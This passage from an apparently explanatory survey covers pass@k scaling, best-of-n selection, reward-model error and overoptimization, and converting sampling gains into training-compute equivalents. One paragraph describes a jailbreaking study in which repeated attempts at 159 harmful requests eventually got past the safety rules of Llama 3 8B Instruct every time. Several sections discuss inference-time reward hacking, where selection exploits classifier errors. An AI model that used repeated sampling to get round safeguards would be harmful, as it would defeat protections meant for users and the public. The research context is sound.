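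After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k. The unsolved ones mostly have p around 1/k or lower, so the average depends on how many problems lie that close to zero. Suppose that for small p the density of problems is proportional to p^(b−1), with C as the constant of proportionality. Since (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp) for small p, the average failure rate for large k is

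∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for any given b. Adding up many exponential curves with different rates thus produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in the average implies this pile-up of problems near zero.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts. With b = 0.5, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts.

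One exception supports this explanation. In a study of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, researchers tried each of 159 harmful requests repeatedly. For most models, average failures fell as a power law with more attempts, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct they fell faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had eventually succeeded against that model, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the average.

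A power law can't hold indefinitely on a finite test. Once the number of samples, k, is large enough that the model will probably solve even the hardest solvable problem, the failure rate falls exponentially towards the share of problems it has no chance of solving (p = 0).

### Predicting large samples from small ones

Drawing 10,000 samples for every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict pass@k for large k from fewer samples. The usual method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) tested this method against records with 10,000 samples per problem. The extended lines were often badly wrong and could rise to pass rates above 1, which is impossible.

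A straight line has no upper limit. The estimates for different values of k also come from the same samples, and some are noisier than others, yet regression treats them as independent and equally reliable. Moreover, a power law usually appears only at large k, which a small experiment does not reach.

Kazdan and colleagues instead modelled the distribution of p across problems. They assumed that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β, and chose the values that best explained how often the model had succeeded on each problem. The combination of beta-distributed success rates and random successes is called a beta-binomial model. Its prediction is

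pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The prediction can never exceed 1, and because a beta distribution is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, α plays the part of Schaeffer and colleagues' b.

They also changed how samples are divided among problems. The next attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties broken in favour of the problem with the fewest attempts. Drawing more samples on a problem that the model solves half the time would add almost no information about pass@1,000. For a simplified version of the estimate, they derived the allocation that would be best if every p were known. It gives the most samples to problems with p near 1/(2k), or one success in 2,000 attempts when k is 1,000.

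With an average of one to 100 samples per problem, the combined method came closest to the 10,000-sample results across the models and datasets tested. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the new allocation, because its separate benefit was clear only on artificial data. The records also can't be used to measure success rates much below one in 10,000, and developers of leading models may need predictions for far more attempts.

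Any prediction of how the best output will improve with more samples depends on an assumption about the problems the model has not yet solved. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) gives an example. If a model has failed a problem 256 times, its chance of success on each attempt could be 0.001 or 0.00001, because that many failures is quite likely at either rate. Over 4,096 attempts, however, the model would have a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once at the higher rate and only a 4% chance at the lower one.

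*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that if an experimenter draws n samples for every problem and pools the counts, the data determine pass@k up to k = n but generally no further. Adding more problems does not raise this limit. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the counts from 16 samples per problem were compatible with a pass@1,000 anywhere from 83% to 99.9%, while the full records gave 93.3%. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to between 93.2% and 93.4%. This narrower range assumes an unlimited supply of similar problems, and a real test with 128 problems would leave more uncertainty.

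Singh and Singh also tried the beta-binomial forecast on four sets of records. On three it predicted too many failures, by between 6% and 43%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it predicted that Llama-3-70B-Instruct would fail on 0.001% of problems after 1,000 attempts, when the best estimate was 0.21%. The error came from a single hard problem that a smooth curve fitted mainly to easy ones did not capture. An error of a fifth of a percentage point hardly matters for predicting the score, but here it understates the number of remaining failures by a factor of about 200.

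### Predicting the gain from cheaper measurements

A developer with dozens of models may only want to know which would benefit most from selection. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, studied 56 combinations of model, further training and task, 40 in mathematics and 16 in programming. They defined the gain as the accuracy of the answer that a reward model ranked highest among 64 samples, minus the average accuracy of a single sample. The reward model can miss a correct answer, so this gain can be smaller than the rise in pass@k.

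Their predictor uses four statistics of the sampled answers: how much the answers to a prompt agree, how much that agreement varies between prompts, how much the outputs vary in length, and how early the first correct answer appears. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by measured gain, where 1 would mean identical orders. Accuracy on one attempt predicted the measured ranking poorly, with a correlation of −0.24.

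Most of the information seems to come from how varied the answers are. On 50 of the combinations, average entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its samples over different answers, had a correlation of 0.889 by itself, compared with 0.890 for all four statistics together. This makes sense because selection can't help if a model gives the same answer 64 times.

The method saves only the reward model's scoring, which takes about 30 minutes on a graphics processor for each combination. It still needs 64 samples for each of 200 prompts with known answers. When Zhang and Li fitted an earlier version with 18 statistics to mathematics and applied it to programming, it tended to put the combinations in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.56. This may be partly because it compared programs by their function names and inputs, and programs that match in both can behave quite differently.

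### From one model's curve to the next model

In all of these methods, the model's success rate on each problem stays fixed as k grows. Training a successor changes those rates, and the older model's curve does not show which ones will change or by how much. In the example of two models that score 5%, a successor to the second might learn to solve the half of the tasks that its predecessor never solved, and samples from the predecessor would not have indicated this, however many were drawn.

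*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model of learning in which the pass@k curve depends on the amount of training. If real models behave similarly, a forecaster can't assume that a successor will have the same curve with a higher starting point. Brown and colleagues did find curves of similar shape within model families, but a forecaster needs data from more than one model to measure the distance between the curves.

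*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses several models in this way. It fits one formula to accuracy as a function of model scale and log₂ k, the number of selection bits, then uses it to predict the single-attempt accuracy of larger models left out of the fit. Including results for larger k generally gave better forecasts than a baseline, though the study's main method, an ensemble, did better still. Like Hu and colleagues' experiment, the study needed results from models of several sizes.

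## How errors in the quality classifier distort the result

The gains calculated so far assume a selector that always finds the best output. Nobody has such a selector for poems, and even for programs, the tests usually used instead let some faulty work through. A forecaster therefore measures the output that an imperfect selector ranked highest, which may be much worse than the best one in the pool.

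### How a classifier learns to rank

Most quality classifiers learn from comparisons. Developers start with a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, the score s. They then train it on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, along with readers' choices between them. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

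Training adjusts the classifier to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Readers should prefer A to B 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 7 can't be interpreted without the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

Some early systems had no classifier and ranked samples by the probability that the generating model gave them. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a version of Codex given extra training on short functions. One random sample solved 37.7% of their problems. The most probable of 100 samples, averaging over tokens, solved 44.5%, and a perfect selector would have solved 77.5%. Ranking by probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over random choice. It would probably do worse on poems, because highly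 probable text tends to be ordinary.

### The cost of a noisy ranking

Suppose that, among poems for one prompt, score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r. A poem whose score is z standard deviations above the mean then has an average quality of only rz standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is the ideal gain from the last section, so

expected true gain = r × ideal gain.

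With r = 0.5 and n = 100, the true gain is 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.51. In the earlier example, where poems average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, the selected poem has a true quality of about 63 points instead of 75.

The loss from classifier error is larger when measured by the number of samples needed. To match a successor whose typical poem is one standard deviation better, a perfect selector needs four samples, while a selector whose scores correlate with true quality at r = 0.5 needs 27. For a successor two standard deviations better, they need 27 and 18,000. Two teams studying the same pair of models could therefore report sample counts that differ by a factor of several hundred only because one had a better classifier.

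Like σ, r has to be measured among outputs for the same prompt, because pooling outputs from different prompts can raise r when the classifier is only recognising which prompts are easy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the difference on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults. A model that scored proposed repairs ranked a correct one above an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from different faults, and 75% of the time when both were for the same fault.

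The winner's own score is a worse guide to its quality than r suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals true quality plus an independent error. If both are normal and the errors average zero,

expected true quality = μ + (score − μ) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where μ is the mean quality. The fraction equals r², so at r = 0.5 only a quarter of the winner's apparent lead is real. In the poem example the scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the best of 100 receives about 100 points on average for a poem worth 63.

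The poem with the top score is usually both good and overrated by the classifier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A forecaster who knows r can correct for the overestimate by shrinking the score towards the mean, provided the classifier's errors are no worse among the top-scoring outputs than elsewhere.

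### How far selection moves the outputs

Whether that proviso holds depends partly on how unusual the selected outputs are. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected output, they take the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made it, and average the results.

For best-of-n the calculation is short. Let u be an output's rank by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Without selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density nu^(n−1), and the average of its natural logarithm is

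ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because E[ln u] = −1/n for the winner. The result is 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Best-of-100 moves the distribution by 5.2 bits, somewhat less than its 6.6 selection bits, because the winner's rank still varies from one batch to the next.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible answers and gives each half the time, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice, as with poems, but it can greatly overstate the divergence for one-word answers.

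Best-of-n also cannot make any single output more than n times as probable as before. When n is small, the selected poem is therefore one the model might well have written anyway. The same bound limits how often selection picks a rare kind of output that the classifier overrates. Suppose that one poem in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a string of impressive but meaningless images, that always earns the top score. The selected poem will contain the trick 1% of the time when n is 10 and 63% of the time when n is 1,000. A small test of the classifier would probably not include any poem with the trick.

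### When more selection makes the output worse

Gao and colleagues measured this distortion. Because thousands of human ratings would have been expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses written by a GPT-3 model, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used a small model to select the best of n responses and scored the selected response with the gold model.

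The small model's score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over an unselected response and α and β are constants to fit. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000, where it held.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 samples. Lowering β to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400 samples but raises the maximum gain only from 1 to 1.25. In the experiments, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, and larger versions of that model gave better gold scores.

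Independent noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the small model's score. It doesn't explain why the gold score eventually falls, since with normally distributed noise a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model learns to reward length, even in answers that are far too long.

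The experiment also compared two response-writing models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. If this holds more widely, the largest useful n depends mainly on the classifier, and a forecaster can't assume that a stronger generator will make a weak classifier safe at large n. The gold model was a substitute for human judges, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes human judges make.

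Later work has confirmed the rise and fall in some settings, but not as a general law. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true quality of the best of n has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case with no decline, in which the classifier adds the same constant to every output's true quality and so ranks the outputs correctly even though every score is wrong.

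Errors at the top of the ranking distort the result most. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' tests, score and quality disagreed only among the top-scoring 5% of responses. With 50 samples, the selected response comes from that group 92% of the time. From about 50 samples on, a rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response gave 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose and then fell as n grew, but kept improving with a more cautious selector.

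How much true quality can a classifier add at best? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They trained classifiers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold gain that each reached at any n. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, their theory predicts

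maximum gain ∝ √(min(log M, K)).

The formula fitted the measured peaks closely, explaining 99.2% of the variation for the smallest classifier. A plain log M fitted almost as well there (99.0%), but curves proportional to M or √M fitted badly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%. Since K is roughly ln n − 1, the formula also implies that the largest useful n grows about in proportion to M. Selecting from ten times as many poems may therefore require about ten times as many human comparisons to train the classifier.

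### Can a weak model sample its way to a stronger one?

The points above concern graded quality. For programs, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, found that when tests are imperfect, a weaker model with unlimited attempts often can't match one attempt by a stronger model. This comparison is very close to the central step of the forecast.

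Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers had written far more thorough ones for extended versions of both sets. They let a model retry each task until a program passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether that program was correct. The models ranged from early open ones, such as Vicuna 7B and Code Llama, to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Most produced at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

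Retrying doesn't make a passing program any more likely to be correct. If a program that passes is correct 80% of the time on some task, it is correct 80% of the time whether it came on the first attempt or the thousandth. Unlimited attempts can't help a weak model catch up, therefore, whenever

P(correct, strong model, one attempt) > P(correct | passes the tests, weak model).

Several of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o on both sets of tasks. In one failure, a program meant to return the positive numbers in a list also cut off their decimals. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

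Stroebl and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show what causes the ceiling. The original tests passed a quarter of the model's wrong programs. On the easier 58% of tasks, 87% of its programs were correct, so a program that passes the tests is correct 96% of the time. On the other 42% of tasks, only 13% were correct, so a passing program is correct 37% of the time. In this simplified picture, unlimited attempts raise the share of tasks with a correct answer from 56% to 72%, and only better tests can raise it further.

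More attempts can even do harm if wrong programs carry a penalty. The model solves the easy tasks early, so a program that first passes after many failures probably belongs to a hard task and is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even when computation was not counted. When the penalty was ten times the reward, making no attempts was best for almost every model.

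*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts found more false passes among answers that had needed more attempts. If 1% of wrong answers pass and only 2% of all answers pass, about half of the passing answers are wrong.

Iyengar's later study gives the exact curve. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, the tests accept a correct program with probability τ, and they accept a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). If the selector picks at random among accepted programs,

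P(success after N attempts) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

which levels off at a/s.

Iyengar also found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with a model's ability on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues say that weaker models have more false positives, but they were counting the share of passing programs that are wrong, so both results can be true. If the tests accept every correct program, a model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.02 has a ceiling of 85%, and one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a ceiling of 97%. More of the stronger model's wrong programs pass, but it writes so few of them that a passing program is more likely to be correct. Its first attempt is correct 90% of the time, which is already above the weaker model's ceiling.

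The size of the gap is open to dispute, because the extended tests are imperfect too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one that inspected programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only about half were wrong. Some of the tasks are ambiguous, for instance about what a function should do with an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues removed tasks with clearly faulty tests. They expected such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models alike, but did not test this. They also relied on human-written tests, whereas in practice tests written by models are more common and bring errors of their own.

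The result shows a limit on what a weak selector can find, but it is little evidence of what the weak model can write, because a correct program may well have been among the samples the selector rejected or didn't choose. A forecaster who both selects and grades with the original tests will see the weak model catch up with the stronger one when it hasn't. If the forecaster grades properly but still selects with the original tests, the weak model's curve will level off below the stronger model's, and the forecaster may wrongly conclude that the weak model can't produce anything better.

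### A classifier for prose

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a fairly small model, ModernBERT-Large, as a quality classifier for prose. They used 1,000 paragraphs written by language models, each paired with a version edited by a professional writer. Both versions had scores from 1 to 10, and the edited one counted as the better of the two. The model learned both to choose the better of two paragraphs and to score a single paragraph.

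On a collection of 4,729 earlier judgments of writing quality, the classifier agreed with the human choice 74% of the time, while GPT-4o without examples agreed 41% of the time, worse than guessing. The classifier's accuracy varied widely with the kind of comparison. It almost always preferred human writing to AI imitations of it, but that ability does not help in selecting among a model's own outputs. It was right 73% of the time on a test set of the same kind as its training data, 67% when both texts were by people, and 51% on choices made by ordinary chatbot users.

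To test selection itself, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 first drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, generated 20 edited versions of each, and let the classifier choose the best. Nine professional writers, three per set, then ranked the first draft, a random edit and the chosen edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits. The researchers had first discarded any edit that scored below the original draft. This gave the random edit a small advantage, so the test, if anything, understates how much selection adds.

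The writers agreed with the classifier on 66% of pairs overall. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart. Under the normal model, the correlation that corresponds to a rate of agreement A on random pairs is

r = sin(π(A − ½)),

so 66% implies r ≈ 0.48, almost the value in the poem example. The best of 20 would then gain about 0.9 standard deviations instead of an ideal 1.87. This is only a rough estimate. The pairs often included the classifier's top choice, which widens the score gaps and raises agreement, while disagreements among the writers lower it.

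### Which selectors can support a forecast

If the classifier rejects some correct outputs more or less at random, the forecaster needs more samples but can still trust the selected output. Accepting incorrect outputs is a more serious error, because the selected output may then be wrong and more samples don't help. Most of the error rates below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Selector | Measured errors | Use in a forecast |
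|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Guarantees the proof, but not that the formal statement matches the intended problem; automatic translation plus proof was right 84.5% of the time | Very strong if a person has checked the statement |
| Answer key for mathematics | At least 99% of accepted answers correct; misses 7 to 14% of correct ones | Strong, if guessing is unlikely |
| Test suite | 80 times as many tests cut HumanEval scores by up to 19 to 29% | Good only with thorough tests |
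| Trained verifier (AceMath-7B-RM) | Accepts 2.0% of wrong answers, rejects 39.2% of correct ones | Usable once measured on the task at hand |
| Model judge, on MATH problems | Accepts 33.6% of wrong answers, rejects 16.2% of correct ones | Weak alone |
| Prose classifier | Agrees with professional writers on 66% of pairs | Usable for modest n, with a correction for r |
| Human reader | No error rate for taste; readers disagree | Closest to what the forecast is about, but slow |

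Since a forecaster aims to learn what the model can produce, they can sample on old problems and select with the answer key, whereas a user needs a selector that works on new problems. The difference can be large. Iyengar reports that a majority vote over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to MATH problems stayed near 43% accuracy, while 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the samples.

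Adding more model judges is an unreliable way to correct these errors, because the judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that, for a third of them, at least six of eight judges had accepted the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used together as judges, were worth about two independent votes. Extra judges did help on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a forecaster has to measure the benefit for each kind of task.

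The selected output can be read as a minimum, a point estimate or a ceiling for the successor's quality, and each reading requires something different from the selector. A minimum requires only confidence that the output is as good as it seems, so a strict selector is enough. A point estimate also requires r, measured on the same kind of prompt. The ceiling is the most vulnerable to selector errors, because the selector may have missed a better output in the pool.

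### Keeping the judge separate

These results show how important it is to keep the judge of the final comparison separate from the selector. In the poem example, the selector gave the winning poem 100 points when it was worth 63. Stroebl and colleagues note that the gaps they found would have been invisible if the original tests had been used both to select outputs and to judge the final comparison.

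A judge that differs from the selector can still share its errors. Suppose both have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. If their errors are unrelated, the judge's scores are noisy but correct on average, and the measured gain for the best of 100 outputs averages 12.5 points, which is the true gain. If they share enough errors for their scores to correlate at 0.6, which is quite possible for two models with similar training data, the measured gain averages 30 points. A mediocre judge whose errors are unrelated to the selector's is therefore better than a more accurate one that shares the selector's errors, although it takes more comparisons to average out the noise.

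The judge's errors can also favor one model over the other. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones. Such a judge would make the successor look too good and inflate the matching n. Iyengar found a milder bias in reward models. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B model. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, about the number expected by chance. Anyone who compares an older model's selected outputs with a successor's typical ones should therefore check the judge against human ratings or known answers separately for each model.

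## How much extra training a given amount of selection is worth

A forecaster who knows how much selection improves a model's output still has to work out how much more training a successor would need to do as well on its first attempt. If the best of 100 poems beats a typical one by as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would, it previews the typical poem of a model trained with ten times the computation. A point estimate requires this conversion from n, the number of outputs sampled, to the training computation of a particular successor.

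In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) use the term "compute-equivalent gain" for the factor by which training computation would have to increase to match an improvement made without retraining. Their method has four steps when applied to selection.

1. Measure a model's typical score. Call its training computation C.
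2. Measure the same model's score with selection.
3. Estimate the computation C′ at which a model from the same family would reach the second score in a single attempt.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step requires a curve of typical scores for models of several sizes. In this invented example, the second column shows the effect of more training, and the third shows the effect of more samples.

| Factor | Score with that much more training, one attempt | Score with that many samples, same model |
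|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 28% |
| 100 | 40% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 40% |

The best of 100 samples scores 35%, halfway between the scores for 10 and 100 times the training. Selecting the best of 100 is therefore worth about 32 (10^1.5) times the training computation. Researchers usually measure both sampling and training in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so here two orders of magnitude of sampling replace 1.5 of training. Returns diminish as samples increase, with the first tenfold increase worth 0.8 orders of magnitude of training and the third only 0.5.

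Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating a token takes about 2N. If a developer increases N and D by the same factor, 100 times the training computation produces a model ten times as large, which needs ten times as much computation per answer. In the example, 1,000 samples from the small model match the larger one. Generating them takes 1,000 times as much computation as one answer from the small model, but only 100 times as much as one answer from the larger model. A company choosing between the models cares about the second figure, while a forecaster needs the first, because it is n, the number of samples.

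### The Epoch report's figures

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much inference compute can replace training compute, using published results for AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for coding competitions. When programs are easy to verify, the system can check every one it generates, and up to six orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace about three of training compute. When programs are hard to verify, it can submit only ten, however many it generates, and 1.45 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace one of training compute. Beyond these limits, they considered the trade inefficient, because saving another order of magnitude of training compute would take more than six of inference compute.

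The figure is much less certain when outputs are easy to verify. Villalobos and Atkinson assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve as samples increase, and that the curve is steeper for models with more training. They fitted this to a small amount of data and extended it over twice the range the data covered. The exchange rate also varied along the fitted curves. In small models, three or four orders of magnitude more inference compute replaced two orders of magnitude of training compute, while near perfect accuracy, six replaced four. On mathematics problems, Minerva's score levelled off even when every sample counted. Villalobos and Atkinson said they had low confidence in their formula, which is wrong if AlphaCode's score would also level off with enough samples.

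The report's worked example, AlphaCode, gives two numbers for the extra inference that saves one order of magnitude of training. The text says 1.5 orders of magnitude, while the figure caption also mentions three, because the two numbers have different baselines. A heavily sampled small model uses 1.5 orders more inference than one run of the larger model it matches, and three orders more than one run of its own. Part of the gap arises because the larger model takes more computation to run. Ten times the training computation usually means a model three to ten times as large, which accounts for between half an order and one order of the difference. The report does not derive the rest.

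The relevant figure for a forecast is three orders of magnitude, which implies drawing about 1,000 samples to preview a model with ten times the training. Someone who used 1.5 orders of magnitude instead would draw about 30 samples and underestimate the later model.

Villalobos and Atkinson's claim that existing models could simulate ones larger than any yet built depends on a gain of two orders of magnitude, roughly the difference in training computation between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Repeated sampling gains only one order of magnitude when answers are hard to check. A gain of two requires either a task whose answers are easy to check or a combination of techniques, such as sampling together with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They pointed out that a model has less to gain if it already uses a lot of inference. Leading models now routinely reason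 at length, so they have less to gain than models did in 2023.

### Small models with verifiers against larger ones

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made an earlier and more direct measurement in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced the GSM8K problems. They trained a six-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second model of the same size to predict the label. On new problems, this verifier's top-ranked solution out of 100 was right slightly more often than a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems, so selection was worth a roughly 30-fold increase in model size.

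Davidson and colleagues estimated a similar gain in training computation, as distinct from model size, of more than 26-fold. They estimated that the method uses 200 times as much inference computation as a single answer, since the verifier has to process every solution too. An increase of 2.3 orders of magnitude in inference computation was therefore worth at least 1.4 orders of magnitude in training computation. This exchange rate depended heavily on the verifier. A verifier trained on few problems gave no benefit, and beyond 400 samples per problem the score began to fall, probably because the search was turning up wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

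Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 that used extra inference with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They gave both the same total budget for training and use. If the larger model has M times the parameters and trains on the same text, its training and inference both cost M times as much. The smaller model can spend what it saves on inference, which may grow by a factor of

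M + 3(M − 1)/R,

where R is the number of tokens the model generates in use divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14, the factor is about 258 for R = 0.16, 63 for R = 0.79 and 16 for R = 22, the three cases they examined.

They divided MATH problems into five difficulty levels, according to how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Extra inference was generally the better use of the budget on easy and medium problems or when R was low, while the larger model generally did better on hard problems or when R was high. Extra inference improved results very little on the hardest problems.

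A forecaster needs the two models' scores to match, even if their computing budgets differ. The result for the hardest problems is therefore the most troubling, because the smaller model's selected answers gave little sign of what the larger model could solve. Snell and colleagues also used more efficient methods than best-of-n, such as having the model revise its answers, and chose the method to suit each level of difficulty. At best, this matched the accuracy of best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. A forecaster who applied their results to plain best-of-n would overestimate how much extra training a given number of samples is worth.

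### Sampling across a family of models

The law that Hu and colleagues found for rare successes helps explain why difficulty matters so much. Since a model with N parameters succeeds at a rate of exp(−cN^−α), making it m times larger changes a success rate p to

p^(m^−α).

The number of samples a small model needs to match a larger one depends on how hard the problem is. If α is 0.3, ten times the parameters make the exponent about one half, so the new success rate is about the square root of the old one. On a problem that the small model solves once in 10,000 attempts, the larger one succeeds once in 100, and the small model needs about 100 samples to match it. On a problem that the small model solves a quarter of the time, the larger one succeeds half the time, and three samples are enough.

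Hu and colleagues forecast most accurately when they fitted a separate curve to each problem. When they instead fitted one curve to each task's average, the four forecasts missed by 9% to 21%, even though the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit. Some tasks did not follow the law. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up deliberately odd patterns from examples, success rates rose faster than the law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed in all 100,000 attempts. An exchange rate taken from small models would underestimate the gain from size on tasks like these.

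Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted curves over a much wider range. They used the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at several stages of training, and tested each on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. For each number of attempts k, they assumed

−log(pass@k) = E(k) + A(k)/C^α(k),

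where C is training computation and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each k. On GSM8K, α rose from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000. Ten times the training therefore reduces the part of −log(pass@k) that training can affect by 24% for one attempt and by 58% for 10,000. Since heavily sampled scores respond differently to training from single attempts, the exchange rate between the two changes as models grow.

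The forecasts were tested by holding out the results of the model trained with the most computation and predicting them from models trained with less. For k = 1 and k = 100, predictions became reliable once the fit included a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target's training computation, with errors of around 10% in −log(pass@k). If the true pass rate is 5%, an error of that size could put the prediction anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%. For k = 10,000, the fit needed a model within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the relative errors were larger. Because these tests predict pass@k from pass@k at the same k, they don't show whether a small model's results over many attempts predict a large model's results on a single attempt.

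To convert a selected score into training computation, one has to find where the single-attempt curve reaches the same score, and it may never do so. The fitted constant E(1) for GSM8K is about 2, which means that single attempts by Pythia-style models would level off at e^−2, or 14%, with unlimited training. A second formula, which treats parameters and training tokens separately, predicted the largest model's performance about as well but implies a limit of only 2%. Neither limit applies to language models in general, since *TinyGSM* (2023) had already reported a 1.3-billion-parameter model that scored 68% on single attempts after training on better data.

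Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put training and sampling into one formula. The loss in this case is the average of −log(pass@k) over problems, and they modelled it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

with N parameters, D training tokens and k samples. They fitted this to 85 models and used it to predict 21 others that had trained on far more text for their size. The predictions were slightly optimistic, with an error of 2.8%. A second approach, which modelled accuracy directly, missed by 8.4%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the formula has not been tested anywhere near the size of leading models.

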